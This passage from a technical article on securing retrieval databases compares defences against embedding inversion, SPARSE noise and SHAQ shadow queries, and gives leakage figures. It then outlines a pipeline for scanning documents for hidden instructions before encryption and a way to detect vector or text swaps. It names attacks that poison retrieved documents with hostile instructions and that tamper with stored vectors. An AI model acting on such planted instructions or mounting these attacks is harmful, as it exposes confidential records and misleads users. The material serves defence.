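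The advantage was larger for some details in hospital notes. At an ε of 10, SPARSE reduced leakage of patients' sex from 88% to 28%, compared with 43% for evenly spread noise. Leakage of diseases fell from 70% to 18% with SPARSE and to 23% with evenly spread noise.

Simpler attacks can be harder to stop. On a different collection, also at an ε of 10, SPARSE cut leakage from 60% to 19% under vec2text, but from 53% to 30% under Song and Raghunathan's word-list attack. A defence tested only against vec2text may therefore look stronger than it is.

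SPARSE also protects only what the user lists. It adds very little noise to entries that seem harmless, so the mathematical guarantee is weak for any secret those entries carry. For example, a clinic that listed diseases and names could leave details of the rescue of the trawler Silver Tern largely unprotected.

### Storing questions instead of documents

Feng and colleagues instead propose a system called SHAQ, in which a language model reads each document and writes ten "shadow queries", questions or short phrases that someone might use to search for it. The vector database stores these queries' vectors in random order and never holds the document's own vector. A separate list links each query to its document. For the handbook's page on parental leave, one query might be "How many weeks can new fathers take?" An employee who asks something similar gets the page, but an attacker who inverts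 that query's vector gets only the query.

Across ten public collections, SHAQ's search quality, measured by NDCG, ranged from 0.07 below to 0.04 above that of an unprotected system. SHAQ also protected the text better than noise with a σ of 0.01. Reconstructions averaged a ROUGE-1 score of 91 without protection, 40 with noise and 27 with SHAQ.

An attacker who knows about SHAQ can do better by collecting the vectors that seem to belong to one document, inverting them and having a language model combine the results. This raised the average score to 34. On three of the ten collections, the informed attack on SHAQ recovered more than the standard attack on noisy vectors. Feng and colleagues did not test an equally informed attack on noisy vectors, so SHAQ's advantage over noise could be larger or smaller than these averages suggest.

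The scores also measure shared words, so they can miss a single question that reveals the most sensitive fact in a document. For example, "Why did Margaret Ellison start taking bisoprolol?" shares few words with the clinic's letter but reveals the patient and the drug. In the tests, 48% to 80% of a document's tokens appeared in at least one of its ten queries. Removing names before writing the queries would help for the same reasons as removing them before embedding.

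All the attacks on SHAQ used documents cut to 32 tokens. Feng and colleagues checked that search also works with full-length documents, but had no inversion attack suited to documents of that length. SHAQ needs ten times as many vectors. The language model also has to read every document, so using a hosted model would disclose the whole collection to another provider.

### Inspecting documents before encrypting them

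Encryption hides hostile documents as well as confidential ones. A filter can't detect hidden instructions in encrypted text, and a provider that stores only encrypted text can't scan it for the organisation. The organisation therefore has to finish checking documents before it encrypts them.

1. Extract the text on an isolated machine.
2. Check it for hidden text and hostile content, and quarantine anything suspicious.
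3. Replace personal details.
4. Embed the chunks and test which questions retrieve them.
5. Add noise to the vectors or encrypt them, encrypt the text, and upload both.

The second step comes before the third because replacing names can alter the evidence that a filter looks for. The organisation should also keep the means to decrypt the collection on its own machines, so that it can rescan old documents when researchers discover new kinds of attack. Alternatively, it can run the scanner inside an enclave.

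Distance-preserving encryption doesn't prevent tampering either. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* notes that one such scheme preserves the geometry of the vectors, so an attacker can plan hostile vectors directly in the encrypted space. An intruder with write access might not need hostile vectors, because they could swap two encrypted texts without decrypting anything, for example attaching the parking page to the vector for parental leave. To detect swaps, the organisation can store an authentication code for each chunk, which is a short value calculated from both its text and its vector using a secret key. After a swap the code no longer matches, so the software can reject the chunk before it reaches the language model.
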